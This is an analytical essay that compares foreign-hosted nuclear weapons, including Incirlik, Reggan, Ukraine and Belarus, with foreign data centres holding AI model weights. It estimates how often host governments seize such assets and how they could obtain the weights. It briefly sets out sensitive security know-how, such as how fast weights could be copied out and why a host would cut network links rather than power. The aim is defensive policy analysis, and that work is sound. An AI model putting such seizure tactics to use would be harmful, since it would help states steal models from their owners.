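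The danger could have been greater if the United States had not already reduced its nuclear presence. Until 1996 it kept about 20 bombs at Akinci, the base that became the plotters' headquarters. If the bombs had still been there, a small American squadron would have been guarding them in the middle of the rebellion.

A short split of this kind would be much more dangerous for a hosted AI model than for nuclear weapons. The plotters used Incirlik for less than a day, which was probably too little time to defeat a modern PAL. A faction that held a data centre for twelve hours and could read the weights could copy a two-terabyte model more than 20 times over a 10-gigabit connection. If the coup then failed, the restored government might sincerely promise to protect the model after the plotters had already taken copies abroad.

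If governments shared a key and one country split into factions, the partners would have to decide, possibly overnight, which faction could use that country's share. If any six of nine shares were enough, they could ignore that share until the crisis ended, but if every member had to consent, whichever faction held it could block the other members. The owner would also need a plan for losing local power and access to the site, since a data centre uses far more electricity than fuel flown in from abroad could easily supply.

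### The records that remain secret

The American guards' logs and sensor data from 15 and 16 July would show whether any Turkish unit approached the inner fence. They might also show whether the Turkish troops outside were still following Van's orders and whether the power cut interrupted any alarms. If the alarms kept working and nobody approached the fence, Woolf's assessment of a short crisis would be much stronger.

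Answering Blechman and Heeley's question about a long conflict would require other documents. The most important are the plans for holding the storage area without outside power or Turkish consent, including how many days of fuel the guards had and how quickly reinforcements could reach them. Transport aircraft could bring reinforcements from Aviano, roughly 2,000 kilometres away, in about three hours, but only if the aircraft could land. The guards' standing orders would show whether they could disable the bombs themselves or had to wait for Washington to send permission over a damaged communications network.

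The evacuation reviews would show whether American officials thought they could remove the bombs against Turkey's wishes. A record of when bombs left Incirlik, how many left, and whether Turkey agreed to each flight would show how difficult any withdrawal was.

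## Other hosts that had foreign nuclear weapons within reach

There is no public record of a host government seizing an American nuclear weapon, at Incirlik or anywhere else. Hosts may seldom have wanted one, or some may have wanted one and been stopped. Four other crises help distinguish these explanations, because in each, people with their own aims had another government's nuclear weapons within reach.

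### Algeria, April 1961

France was preparing to test a plutonium bomb at Reggan, in the Algerian Sahara, when four generals took over Algiers to stop President de Gaulle from letting Algeria become independent. Algeria was then legally part of France, so the threat came from France's own army. But the rebels were in much the same position as a hostile host state, because they held the country around the bomb while the government that owned it was across the sea.

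The security analyst Bruno Tertrais reconstructs the events in a chapter of *Nuclear Weapons Security Crises* (2013), using witnesses' memoirs and information from the French atomic energy commission. A colonel ran the base, where up to 10,000 people worked, and General Jean Thiry ran the tests. Both answered to Paris for the tests and depended on Algiers only for supplies. By the first morning of the revolt, 22 April, the rebels could count on about 25,000 troops. The commander of French forces in the Sahara soon joined them and ordered the base to obey.

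The rebels' leader, General Maurice Challe, knew Thiry well and telephoned him. According to the physicist Yves Rocard, Challe asked him not to set off his "little bomb" but to "keep it for us, it will always be useful". De Gaulle wanted it set off. The technicians had planned to test the bomb on or after 1 May, but Paris told them to hurry.

Thiry hesitated, and may have used a forecast of bad winds as an excuse to wait and see who would win. Some of the troops at Reggan openly sympathised with the revolt, so the colonel kept the armoured units out in the desert on a supposed exercise. A heavily guarded convoy set off for the bomb's tower with nothing on board, while an engineer drove the vital parts there in his own Citroën 2CV. The bomb went off at 6:05 a.m. on 25 April. The four generals in Algiers had given up about four hours earlier, but nobody at Reggan knew.

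Sources disagree about how close the rebels came to getting the bomb. RAND's *A New Book from Brian Michael Jenkins* (2013), which introduces a book about the episode, says that they "conceivably might have ended up with a nuclear device". Tertrais reports that Jenkins nevertheless came to regard the usual story, that France exploded the bomb to keep it from the rebels, as bunk. Tertrais himself notes that the desert heat was damaging the instruments, which gave the scientists their own reason to hurry, but he has little doubt that politics affected the date.

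The rebels would probably have struggled to use a device built to explode on a tower, but the head of the technical team feared that they would bargain with it. The device had no coded lock. It stayed out of the rebels' hands because Thiry finally obeyed Paris and because France could get rid of it by exploding it, even though that meant a poor test. The explosion released about 0.7–1.2 kilotons, when the scientists had expected 6–18.

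### Greece and Turkey, 1974–75

On 15 July 1974 the military rulers of Greece overthrew the president of Cyprus, and five days later Turkey invaded the island. Greece and Turkey both hosted American nuclear weapons. Few American troops guarded the weapons, while the Turkish army had about 365,000 soldiers and the Greek army 121,000. During the crisis, Secretary of Defense James Schlesinger learned that many short-range weapons in Europe still had no coded locks.

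*The Cyprus Crisis and Discord along NATO’s Southern Flank*, an official US Department of Defense history, recounts that Schlesinger sent an urgent order to the American command in Europe when the Turkish troops landed. Censors have removed the key words, but the order concerned aircraft in Greece and Turkey and taking something "from surface-to-air missiles in Greece". It seems likely that he was having the nuclear weapons taken off the aircraft and missiles and put into storage. This fits a British record in the National Security Archive's collection on Turkey, in which Secretary of State Henry Kissinger assures the British foreign secretary that the nuclear weapons in both countries "had been secured".

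Neither Greece nor Turkey is known to have tried to seize an American nuclear weapon during the 1974 Cyprus crisis. Turkey got 90% of its military equipment from the United States, and Greece's rulers depended on American support for much of their legitimacy at home. The Greek government collapsed within days of Turkey's invasion. In August, its civilian successor pulled Greek forces out of NATO's military command to protest the alliance's failure to stop Turkey. Greece stayed in the Nuclear Planning Group, however, and American bombs stayed in Greece until 2001.

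The danger in Turkey lasted longer. Congress cut off arms supplies in February 1975 because Turkey had used American weapons in its invasion of Cyprus. When the House of Representatives refused in July to relax the ban, Turkey halted American work at four intelligence sites and a radio navigation station. It let Incirlik stay open, but only for NATO missions.

On 9 August President Ford discussed the nuclear weapons in Turkey with Schlesinger and General George Brown, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Something had alarmed them, but the record of what it was is still classified. Brown mentioned that during the takeover of the American sites "a couple of Turks wandered into these areas", presumably the weapons storage areas. To avoid a "nasty incident", Schlesinger proposed telling the Turkish government there had been some mistake and then removing the weapons.

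An American officer who lost contact with the outside world was allowed to open fire. This rule would have made a seizure harder, but it could also have led to a battle between allies if two soldiers got lost while a telephone line was broken. Brown wanted to change the rule, except in the case of an obvious raid. Brown added that the Turks had so far behaved very responsibly.

Indifference to nuclear weapons cannot fully explain why Turkey did not seize the American ones it hosted. In 1966 the American embassy in Ankara heard from a source it considered reliable that a Turkish general and a physics professor had asked the state mining agency to help develop an atomic bomb. The plan apparently went no further. At least a few senior people in Turkey may therefore have wanted a bomb, though they seem to have thought of building one rather than taking an American one.

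### Ukraine, 1991–96

Ukraine came much closer than any NATO host to keeping another state's weapons. When the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, Ukraine had on its territory about 1,900 long-range nuclear warheads, 176 intercontinental missiles, several dozen bombers and a few thousand short-range weapons. Russia, which regarded itself as the owner, kept the launch codes.

The men who guarded the warheads had served in the Soviet forces, and Russia and Ukraine both wanted their loyalty. The introduction to *Nuclear Weapons Security Crises* describes how Ukrainian officers received an order to swear loyalty to Russia because of a communication error. In response, Ukraine's leaders blocked the withdrawal of short-range weapons and tried to gain access to the launch controls of the long-range ones. They also ordered a study of whether Ukraine could bypass the codes.

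The short-range weapons in Ukraine had all gone to Russia by May 1992, but the long-range ones remained. In April President Leonid Kravchuk had claimed "administrative control" of the long-range forces, which meant that Ukraine would pay, house and appoint the people who ran them. Many of those people swore loyalty to Ukraine. In July 1993 the Ukrainian parliament declared that the weapons were Ukraine's property. Kravchuk had a promise that Russia would not launch them without his agreement, but he probably had no technical means of stopping a launch.

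A common estimate is that Ukraine would have needed 12 to 18 months to gain full control of the missiles. It had unusual advantages, because Ukrainian factories had built some of the missiles and their guidance systems. But it could not make warheads or service them properly. The missiles were also designed to reach the United States, so many targets in Russia were too close for them to hit.

The codes were only part of the reason Ukraine never gained operational control of the weapons. It had them for 25 months before it agreed to give them all up, longer than it was estimated to need, so a determined government might have succeeded. But Ukraine's economy was collapsing, and keeping the weapons would have meant losing Western money and recognition and provoking Russia.

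In January 1994, Ukraine agreed with Russia and the United States to send the warheads to Russia, which would send back fuel for Ukrainian nuclear power stations. In the first ten months, Ukraine was to hand over at least 200 warheads and receive fuel containing 100 tonnes of low-enriched uranium. The United States promised money to help dismantle the missiles. That December, Russia, the United States and Britain signed the Budapest Memorandum, in which they promised to respect Ukraine's borders and not to use force against it. The last warheads left in June 1996. Russia broke its promise when it seized Crimea in 2014, and again when it invaded the rest of Ukraine in 2022.

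### Belarus since 2023

Belarus also returned its Soviet warheads in the 1990s, but agreed to become a host again after President Putin announced in March 2023 that he would place weapons there. Putin said in June that the first warheads had arrived, and President Alexander Lukashenko said in December that the deliveries were complete. Satellite images show new fences and other construction at a depot near Asipovichy, but no public evidence proves that it holds warheads.

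Russia and Belarus have described the arrangement differently. Russia's defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, said in May 2023 that Russia would keep control of the weapons and decide whether to use them. Lukashenko has talked as if the decision were partly or wholly his, and said in June 2023 that he would not hesitate to use them if Belarus came under attack. Shoigu's account would allow Lukashenko a veto, much as a NATO host can refuse to let its pilots fly, but not the power to order a launch.

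Shoigu's version is more plausible. Russian specialists presumably guard any warheads, as they do at home, and Russia has no obvious reason to hand over the codes. Belarus has aircraft and short-range missiles that could carry the weapons, so it might be able to deliver a warhead if it seized and unlocked one. But Lukashenko relies on Russia for cheap energy, loans and, since the mass protests of 2020, his hold on power. Hosting the weapons strengthens his claim to Russian protection and lets him present himself as the leader of a nuclear-armed country. He risks little by talking as if he controlled them, but he could lose Russia's support, and with it power, if he tried to take control.

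### Bargaining with weapons that the host cannot fire

Other governments paid Ukraine for weapons it could not launch because they wanted to remove the risk that it would eventually learn how, and the risk of accidents or theft in the meantime. Suppose an owner thinks there is a 5% chance that a host will eventually defeat a lock, and would pay $20 billion to prevent that if it were certain to happen. The owner should be willing to pay up to $1 billion (5% of $20 billion) to get the locked weapon back. A better lock lowers that amount, but it only falls to zero if the owner trusts the lock completely.

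An encrypted copy of a model could be worth much less in such a negotiation, because the owner could make it useless by destroying the key.

Turkey showed that a host can bargain without touching the weapons. According to the US Department of Defense, the United States lost over 80% of the information it had been getting from its sites in Turkey through the 1975 closures, and 15% of everything it learned about Soviet missile tests. Congress eased the arms ban in October. In March 1976 the Ford administration signed an agreement that promised Turkey $1 billion over four years, but Congress did not approve it before Ford left office. Schlesinger said that the Turks had learned "their blackmail power over U.S. facilities in Turkey".

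Greece, which had fewer American bases, then asked for a deal like Turkey's and got a provisional offer of $700 million. A Pentagon official warned that other hosts around the world would make unreasonable demands if this continued. If an owner has several hosts, paying one may therefore lead the others to demand more.

Even the owner's freedom to withdraw its weapons can become part of the negotiations. The US Department of Defense's *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978) describes how the military left weapons it no longer needed in one country as possible "bargaining chips" in talks about American rights. Their removal was to be part of the final deal. In March 1977 the State Department delayed the withdrawal of some bombs from another ally until Congress had considered a defence agreement with that country. Censors removed both countries' names, but the second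 was probably Turkey or Greece.

Secrecy sometimes gave the United States more freedom to act. When officials considered withdrawing weapons from one host in 1976, they noted that its government did not know how many there were. The United States could therefore remove them a few at a time without revealing how many had gone.

### A rate from about 400 host-years

One way to quantify this history is to count host-years, where one host-year is one country hosting weapons for one year. The Pentagon hid most of the countries' names in its published list of deployments, but the list is in alphabetical order, which helped researchers match the dates to countries. The first American bombs arrived in Turkey, for example, in February 1959.

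| Host state | American weapons present | Host-years to the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 1954 to about 2007 | 53 |
| Germany (West Germany until 1990) | Since 1955 | 71 |
| Italy | Since 1957 | 69 |
| Turkey | Since 1959 | 67 |
| Netherlands | Since 1960 | 66 |
| Greece | 1960 to 2001 | 41 |
| Belgium | Since 1963 | 63 |
| Total | | 430 |

Some of these dates are approximate, and a few unconfirmed reports say that the bombs left Turkey after 2016, so 400 is a reasonable round figure. It would be higher if it included Canada, South Korea and other countries that once had American weapons.

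No seizures in 400 host-years does not mean that the risk is zero. If the chance of a seizure is *p* in each host-year, the chance of seeing none in *n* host-years is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is close to *e*⁻ⁿᵖ when *p* is small. The largest *p* that is still reasonably consistent with the record is the one that makes this chance 5%. That happens when *np* is about 3, so

*p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n* = 3 ÷ 400 = 0.75% a year.

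Statisticians call this the rule of three. It gives an upper limit with 95% confidence, and the true rate may be far lower. One traditional method for making a single best guess adds two imaginary years to the record, one with a seizure and one without, which gives 1 ÷ 402, or about 0.25% a year.

Both figures depend on the record being complete. Governments have strong reasons to hide a seizure or an attempted one, and whatever alarmed Ford's advisers in August 1975 is still secret. A single hidden seizure would raise the upper limit from 0.75% to about 1.2%.

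The rule also treats every host-year as a separate test, but in most years the host had no reason to seize anything. Belgium, for example, had no such reason in 1985 or 1986, and its alliance and guards were the same in both years. Counting crises may be more informative. Turkey had military coups or interventions in 1960, 1971 and 1980 and a failed coup in 2016, and Greece had coups in 1967 and 1973. The Cyprus war, counted once for each country, and the Turkish base closures of 1975 bring the total to nine. With no seizure in nine crises, the upper limit is about 28% per crisis, so the record does not rule out a serious risk when a host is in turmoil.

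The danger in those crises is also uncertain. Staff of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy said that NATO's supreme commander, General Lauris Norstad, twice almost ordered the evacuation of all the weapons during the Turkish coup of 1960. Norstad denied it and said officers had only checked that the routine evacuation plans were up to date.

The United States also chose which countries hosted its weapons, and it could withdraw the weapons if it became worried about keeping them there. In 1975 the Pentagon considered closing storage sites that many in Congress thought might be overrun in a coup, and a 1976 paper listed "host-country takeover" among the reasons for withdrawing weapons from one ally. The 400 host-years therefore come from countries that the United States trusted enough to stay in, and all of them relied on it for protection against the Soviet Union.

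Countries that nobody had chosen as hosts behaved differently from NATO's hosts. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan had Soviet weapons for about 13 host-years between them after the Soviet Union broke up. If seizure includes taking legal control, Ukraine's declaration of ownership arguably counts as a seizure. One seizure in 13 host-years would be a rate of about 8% a year, more than ten times the upper limit for NATO, although a rate based on one disputed case is very uncertain. There was also at least one attempted theft before the break-up, in January 1990, when rebels in Azerbaijan stormed the perimeter of a Soviet army base and tried to steal the nuclear weapons inside. In response, Moscow hurriedly withdrew its short-range weapons from the smaller republics.

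### Whether the figure applies to AI models

The owner of an AI model should not use 0.75% a year as the upper limit on the risk of seizure by its own hosts. The figure covers seizures of weapons that American troops guarded and that had little use in peacetime, and the world would probably have noticed any such seizure. A host could copy a model secretly and use it the same day, and the nuclear record has no count of anything similar. The figure is most relevant to the narrower risk that a close ally, while still dependent on the owner's country for its defence, will openly send troops or police to take a well-locked copy.

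Even for that risk, the figure would not be very reassuring. With nine hosts over ten years, or 90 host-years, a risk of 0.75% per host per year would give about a 49% chance of at least one seizure, not far below the 60% from an assumed risk of 1%. At the best guess of 0.25%, the chance would still be about 20%. To show with 95% confidence that the ten-year chance was below 5%, an owner would need a record of more than 5,000 host-years without a seizure, which NATO's present five hosts would take about a thousand years to accumulate.

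## What host governments can do to AI data centres

American AI companies already run models in commercial data centres in other countries, with no known American military guard. A host government could send armed police to seize one of those models. It could also use quieter methods that governments have used against foreign companies in other industries.

### Sites in the United Arab Emirates

The best-known foreign site for an American frontier developer is Stargate UAE, a data centre in Abu Dhabi. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE*, it is the first partnership in OpenAI for Countries, a programme to help governments build AI data centres in their own countries (OpenAI, 2025). In return, partner countries invest in OpenAI's data centres in the United States.

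The Emirati company G42 is paying for the buildings, according to IEEE ComSoc's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center*. OpenAI and the American software company Oracle will operate the site. G42's controlling owner, Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, so he is also one of the officials most likely to have a say in any seizure.

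G42 probably owns the chips as well, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* (2026). In November 2026 Epoch AI still listed the site as under construction and expected the first 200 megawatts in December, although its latest satellite image was a year old. That first phase would have the computing power of about 253,000 H100 chips, roughly twice what Europe had at the start of 2026. Reported export agreements suggest that G42, Oracle or both can buy 100,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. A year's purchases could run more than 8,000 copies of a one-terabyte model, at about a dozen chips per copy.

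In its security policy for foreign sites, OpenAI promises that nobody will get access to its models without its direct approval, and that it will assess the risks before deploying each new model. It accepts that some advanced models may be too dangerous to deploy at some sites. But OpenAI does not say, in the policy or in its announcement, who guards the Abu Dhabi site or whether it will keep model weights there. It probably will keep them there, because *Global tech alliance launches Stargate UAE* (2025), a statement on the Emirati president's website, promises fast responses from models running at the site.

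Microsoft has been running AI chips in the Emirates for longer. In November 2025 it reported having the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100s, an older AI chip, in the country and licences to ship the equivalent of 60,400 more. It uses them to "provide access" to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others. Microsoft's agreement with G42 commits both companies to American standards of physical security, but Microsoft does not say who the guards are either.

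"Access" to a model does not prove that its weights are in the country. Karnam Venkata Rajeswari (2026), a moderator on Microsoft's support forum, told a customer that Anthropic managed the machines that ran its Claude models for Microsoft's AI service. The moderator added that the model did not run entirely inside Microsoft's data centres, even if a customer chose a region in Sweden or Germany. A customer in Abu Dhabi might likewise get answers from a model in another country.

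### Sites in Europe and Singapore

OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate Norway* set out a plan for the British company Nscale to build a data centre at Narvik, in the Arctic, and own it jointly with the Norwegian investor Aker. OpenAI was to be the first customer, but it never reached a final agreement with Nscale. In April 2026 Microsoft took the capacity instead, including more than 30,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, and OpenAI now plans to rent it from Microsoft, according to Techzine's *OpenAI scales back Stargate in Europe; Microsoft fills the gap* (2026). If OpenAI puts a model there, it will be renting from Microsoft rather than directly from the building's owners, and a Norwegian court could send an order to any of the companies involved.

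The British plan was more explicit about where the models would run. In *Introducing Stargate UK* (2025), OpenAI promised that its models could run on British computers for work "where jurisdiction matters", including national security. OpenAI was considering up to 8,000 chips at first and 31,000 later. It paused the project in April 2026, citing regulation and energy costs, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026).

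Google goes furthest in putting a model within a foreign government's reach. *New innovations in Google Distributed Cloud* (Sambi, 2026) describes how customers can run Gemini, Google's main family of models, in their own data centres. One version has no connection to the outside world and runs on hardware that Google supplies. Three Singaporean government agencies were to be among its first users, according to Computer Weekly's *Google Cloud brings on-premise Gemini AI to Singapore*. One of them, the Centre for Strategic Infocomm Technologies, belongs to the defence ministry. In these cases the host already has custody of the weights, and only technical locks and its own promises stop it from copying them.

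According to Google Cloud's *Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API documentation*, the version that stays connected protects the weights with confidential computing and Intel's remote attestation. Intel's remote attestation produces the type of signed evidence that the TEE.fail researchers forged, but nobody has publicly shown that their attack works on Google's system. The models that Google offered on Nvidia's newest chips in April 2026 were Flash models, which are smaller and cheaper to run than its most capable ones.

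Anthropic's copies are probably spread more widely, in ordinary cloud data centres. Anthropic's *Where are your servers located?* says the company may send business customers' requests to "select countries" in Europe, Asia and Australia as well as the United States. The page does not name the countries, but Anthropic probably has copies on at least three continents besides North America.

| Site | Owner of the buildings | Who operates the chips | Who guards the site | Are frontier weights there? |
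|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate UAE | G42 | OpenAI and Oracle | Undisclosed | Not stated, but likely once it opens |
| Microsoft's sites in the UAE | Not stated | Microsoft | Undisclosed | Implied, but not stated |
| Narvik, Norway | Nscale and Aker, under the 2025 plan | Nscale, which rents them to Microsoft | Undisclosed | Not stated |
| Stargate UK | Not stated | Nscale | Undisclosed | Planned, but OpenAI paused the project |
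| Singaporean agencies using Gemini | Probably the agencies | The agencies, with support from Google | Probably the agencies | Gemini weights, but perhaps not the most capable model |

### Legal orders

A host government would probably use legal powers first. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch government used a 1952 emergency supply act to let its economy minister block or reverse major decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in Nijmegen, while the company's factories kept working. The government feared that the chief executive was moving technology and production to China. Within about a week, a Dutch court had also suspended the chief executive at the request of other Nexperia managers and put almost all of the owner's shares under an administrator.

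The Netherlands has hosted American bombs since about 1960 without any known attempt to take one. That record may be a poor guide to how a host would treat a foreign company's technology. The Dutch government would presumably hesitate longer to seize technology from an American company than from other foreign companies, since it depends on the United States for its defence.

A host government can also give orders in secret. In early 2025 the Washington Post reported that the British government had ordered Apple to give it a way into customers' encrypted backups, under a law that forbids companies to reveal such orders. In response, Apple withdrew its strongest encryption from British users. The law concerns communications, and Britain is not publicly known to have used it to demand model weights. But a similar order could force a data centre's local operator to help copy a model without telling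 the model's owner.

### Pressure on staff

A host government can threaten a foreign company's local employees more easily than the company itself. In September 2021 Russia wanted Google and Apple to remove a voting app made by allies of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny. Officials threatened to prosecute the companies' staff in Russia, and agents went to the home of a senior Google executive in Moscow, according to the Washington Post. Both companies removed the app.

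A host government could arrest local staff and force them to help it get the model's weights. Microsoft has almost 1,000 employees and related staff in the UAE, nearly 100 of them engineers. OpenAI's rule that it must approve everyone with access would not protect an approved engineer from arrest. An owner could reduce this risk by ensuring that nobody in the host country can unlock the weights alone. The host could still force local staff to open doors and explain the equipment, but they would not have the key to the weights.

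### Power and network links

Turkey cut outside power to Incirlik in 2016, and the UAE's fire department cut power to a data centre in 2026 because of a fire. On 1 March, during Iran's attacks on the Gulf, objects struck a site belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, and started the fire. The fire department shut off both the mains power and the generators. AWS was still waiting for permission to turn them back on when it posted the update in 404 Media's *Amazon data centers on fire after Iranian missile strikes on Dubai*.

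Governments can cut network links just as easily. Egypt ordered its internet providers to disconnect almost the whole country for about five days during the 2011 uprising.

These powers are more useful for bargaining than for stealing a model. Cutting the electricity stops the service, but it also clears the readable weights from the chips' memory, leaving only the encrypted files on the drives. A host that wanted the model would do better to leave the electricity on and cut the network. The owner would then lose access to its cameras and logs, and a remote kill switch would no longer work, though an expiring licence would still disable the model.

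### Emergency management and nationalisation

In April 2022, six weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, Germany put the local subsidiary of the Russian gas company Gazprom under a government trustee. It nationalised the subsidiary that November. Russia similarly placed the Danish brewer Carlsberg's Russian business, Baltika, under "temporary management" in July 2023. Carlsberg cancelled Baltika's licences to make its international brands, and Russian police then arrested two Baltika executives.

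Both takeovers kept the business running under new managers. Taking over a data centre this way could be more dangerous than raiding it, because the host would keep the staff, maintenance contracts and customers, and would have months to try to break the security protecting the model. The owner could cancel a licence, as Carlsberg did, but this would restrain the host only if the chips needed that licence to run.

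### Armed entry

German police showed in September 2019 that a state can enter even a well-fortified data centre. About 600 officers took part in an operation against a criminal web-hosting business in a former NATO bunker at Traben-Trarbach. The operators had no lawful way to resist the police, who arrested several suspects at a nearby restaurant and seized a few hundred servers.

Guards at a commercial AI data centre normally work for a private company under local law, so they would have to admit police who arrived with a valid warrant. At Kleine Brogel in Belgium, the American squadron answers to its own commanders and guards the bombs under an agreement between the American and Belgian governments, so Belgian police could not take a bomb by presenting a court order.

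Stargate UAE is close to Al Dhafra Air Base, where American troops are stationed, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). But no published agreement obliges the troops to defend the site, and they are in the UAE with its permission. If they went to the data centre to stop Emirati police, the United States would be using force against a partner to protect a private company's property.

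### Iran's attacks on Gulf data centres

Other states can also threaten a foreign site. Iran attacked Gulf states that host American forces after the United States and Israel began bombing it in February 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that drones hit two AWS data centres in the UAE and that another drone landed near a third centre in Bahrain, damaging it. The strikes damaged the buildings and their power supply, and water used to fight the fires caused more damage.

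Cloud companies normally protect customers from this kind of loss with "availability zones", groups of data centres far enough apart that one accident should not disable them all. In Bahrain the damage spread across several zones and exceeded what AWS had designed its services to withstand, according to InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026). In September AWS told customers that it could not recover data held only in Bahrain or in one of its three Emirati zones. *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) describes the Bahrain region as effectively offline.

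A model's owner would lose much less from such an attack than AWS's customers did, because it would have other copies of the weights. Its main problem would be accounting for the drives. If a missile wrecked a server hall, rescue workers, soldiers and salvage crews might reach the equipment before the owner did, and the owner might never know which drives had burned. Strong encryption of the stored weights would make this much less serious.

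In April Iran's armed forces released a video that threatened Stargate UAE and included a map of its supposed location. The Straits Times reported that the Emirati government has since been revising its plans for the larger surrounding campus, which was originally planned as a single site of 10 square miles. Officials now expect to spread most of the data centres around the country and are considering air defences, underground halls and, for the most sensitive data, sites inside mountains. G42 said work was progressing as planned.

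Spreading the chips across more sites, adding air defences and putting data halls inside mountains would protect the chips from Iran but could weaken the owner's position. The owner would have more sites to guard, and air defences would probably bring Emirati troops closer to the machines. If the host took over a hall inside a mountain, the United States would also find it hard to destroy or recapture.

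### Data embassies

A data embassy is a group of computers that a state keeps in another country, whose government has agreed by treaty not to search or seize them. Estonia created the first in Luxembourg under an agreement signed in 2017. Diplomatic law protects embassies and their archives, but it was unclear whether it would cover rented racks in a commercial data centre, so the agreement gave them similar protection. Luxembourg's officials may not enter the data embassy without Estonia's consent, and the equipment is immune from search, requisition and seizure.

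Estonia chose about ten essential databases to back up in Luxembourg, including its population, land and business registers, so that the state could keep working if an enemy occupied its territory or destroyed its computers. Monaco later made a similar arrangement with Luxembourg. Neither country is known to have had a dispute with Luxembourg over access, but Luxembourg has little reason to want data such as Estonia's land register. The two cases show that the legal arrangement is workable, but neither involved a host that badly wanted the data.

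An AI company could not claim the same immunity on its own, because the immunity belongs to states. The company's government would have to own or lease the site, or the treaty would have to cover private property explicitly. A draft law that Saudi Arabia published in April 2025 would let foreign governments have data centres there under their own law, and would let some private operators apply a foreign state's law to their customers' data. A narrower Bahraini law, in force since 2018, puts foreign customers' data in Bahrain's data centres under the law of the customer's own country.

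Immunity also works only while the host respects it. In April 2024 Ecuadorian police broke into the Mexican embassy in Quito to arrest a former vice-president, which international law plainly forbade. Mexico broke off diplomatic relations, but Ecuador kept its prisoner. A host that broke into a data embassy would likewise keep any weights it could read. The treaty would still help against milder methods, because it would give a local operator a legal reason to refuse a secret order and would turn a quiet search into an open dispute between governments.

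### What a host would lose

A host that seized a model would first lose access to new ones, which would matter within months as the seized model fell behind. The United States can cut off access quickly, as its June 2026 order to Anthropic showed. That order affected allies that had seized nothing, so a host that had taken a model could expect harsher treatment.

Losing access to new chips would take longer to matter. If G42 had 100,000 chips and no spare parts, and 1% of the working chips failed each month, about 79,000 would still work after two years (0.99²⁴ ≈ 0.79). They would be falling behind newer chips by then, but could still run thousands of copies of the seized model. Losing foreign engineers would cause problems sooner, particularly if the host had relied on them to maintain the software and cooling.

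The owner's country can make a broader threat against the host's trade and investments. According to OpenAI, the UAE has committed to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States, some of it in Stargate's American data centres. Washington could freeze those assets, as Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's reserves in 2022. The Straits Times reports that the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China in return for American chips, so it would have to rebuild those ties if it lost its American suppliers.

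The Nexperia case shows how strong retaliation can be. On 4 October 2025, four days after the Dutch order, China banned exports from Nexperia's Chinese factories, which package most of its chips. Carmakers in several countries ran short, and Honda cut production. The Dutch government suspended its order on 19 November, although the court's measures stayed in place. Dutch control of the head office was of limited use without the factories in China. A host that took a complete set of weights and a working data centre would depend less on the owner, at least until the model went out of date.

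AI companies can also depend on their hosts. OpenAI signed agreements in Abu Dhabi covering energy, investment and public services, and Gulf funds were reportedly in talks to join a $20–30 billion financing round (Lee, 2026, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*). A company that needs a host's money may be slow to accuse the host of copying a model, especially if the only evidence is a few odd log entries. The American government would then have to learn of the copying some other way before it could punish anyone.

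Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo from a June 2026 workshop, finds that countries want bargaining power, such as cheap energy or a large market, to deter the United States from cutting them off. It warns that a country may be able to use such power only once, because AI companies would then take their business elsewhere. The same should be true of seizing a model, since the host would get one model and every other AI company would reconsider its sites there. This gives a prosperous host a strong reason to wait, but the reason is much weaker for a government that expects to lose access anyway or thinks the current model is the last one it will need.

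On this evidence, open seizure by a close ally or a Gulf state looks unlikely as long as new models keep arriving and the host expects to receive them. Secret copying is harder to rule out, because a host that isn't caught faces none of these consequences.

### What companies could disclose

AI companies could tell the public much more about their foreign sites without helping thieves. Most usefully, each company could list the countries where it keeps complete weights and the most capable model it keeps in each, leaving out addresses. Anthropic already tells customers which broad regions may process their requests, so naming the countries would be a small step.

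For each host country, an AI company could state whether anyone there, including its own staff, can unlock the weights without approval from abroad. If nobody can, the host would gain much less from an arrest or a court order. The company could also disclose who employs the guards, what the guards must do if police arrive with a warrant, and how long the machines keep readable weights after losing contact with the owner.

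Contracts between the owners, landlords and operators would show whether a landlord such as G42 may enter the server halls in an emergency, and whether a local operator must warn the model's owner about a government order. If the law forbids such a warning, the owner could ask the operator to confirm every month that it has received no order, and treat a missed confirmation as an alarm. Some internet companies have published such notices, called warrant canaries, but courts have rarely tested whether a government can force a company to keep publishing one that is no longer true.
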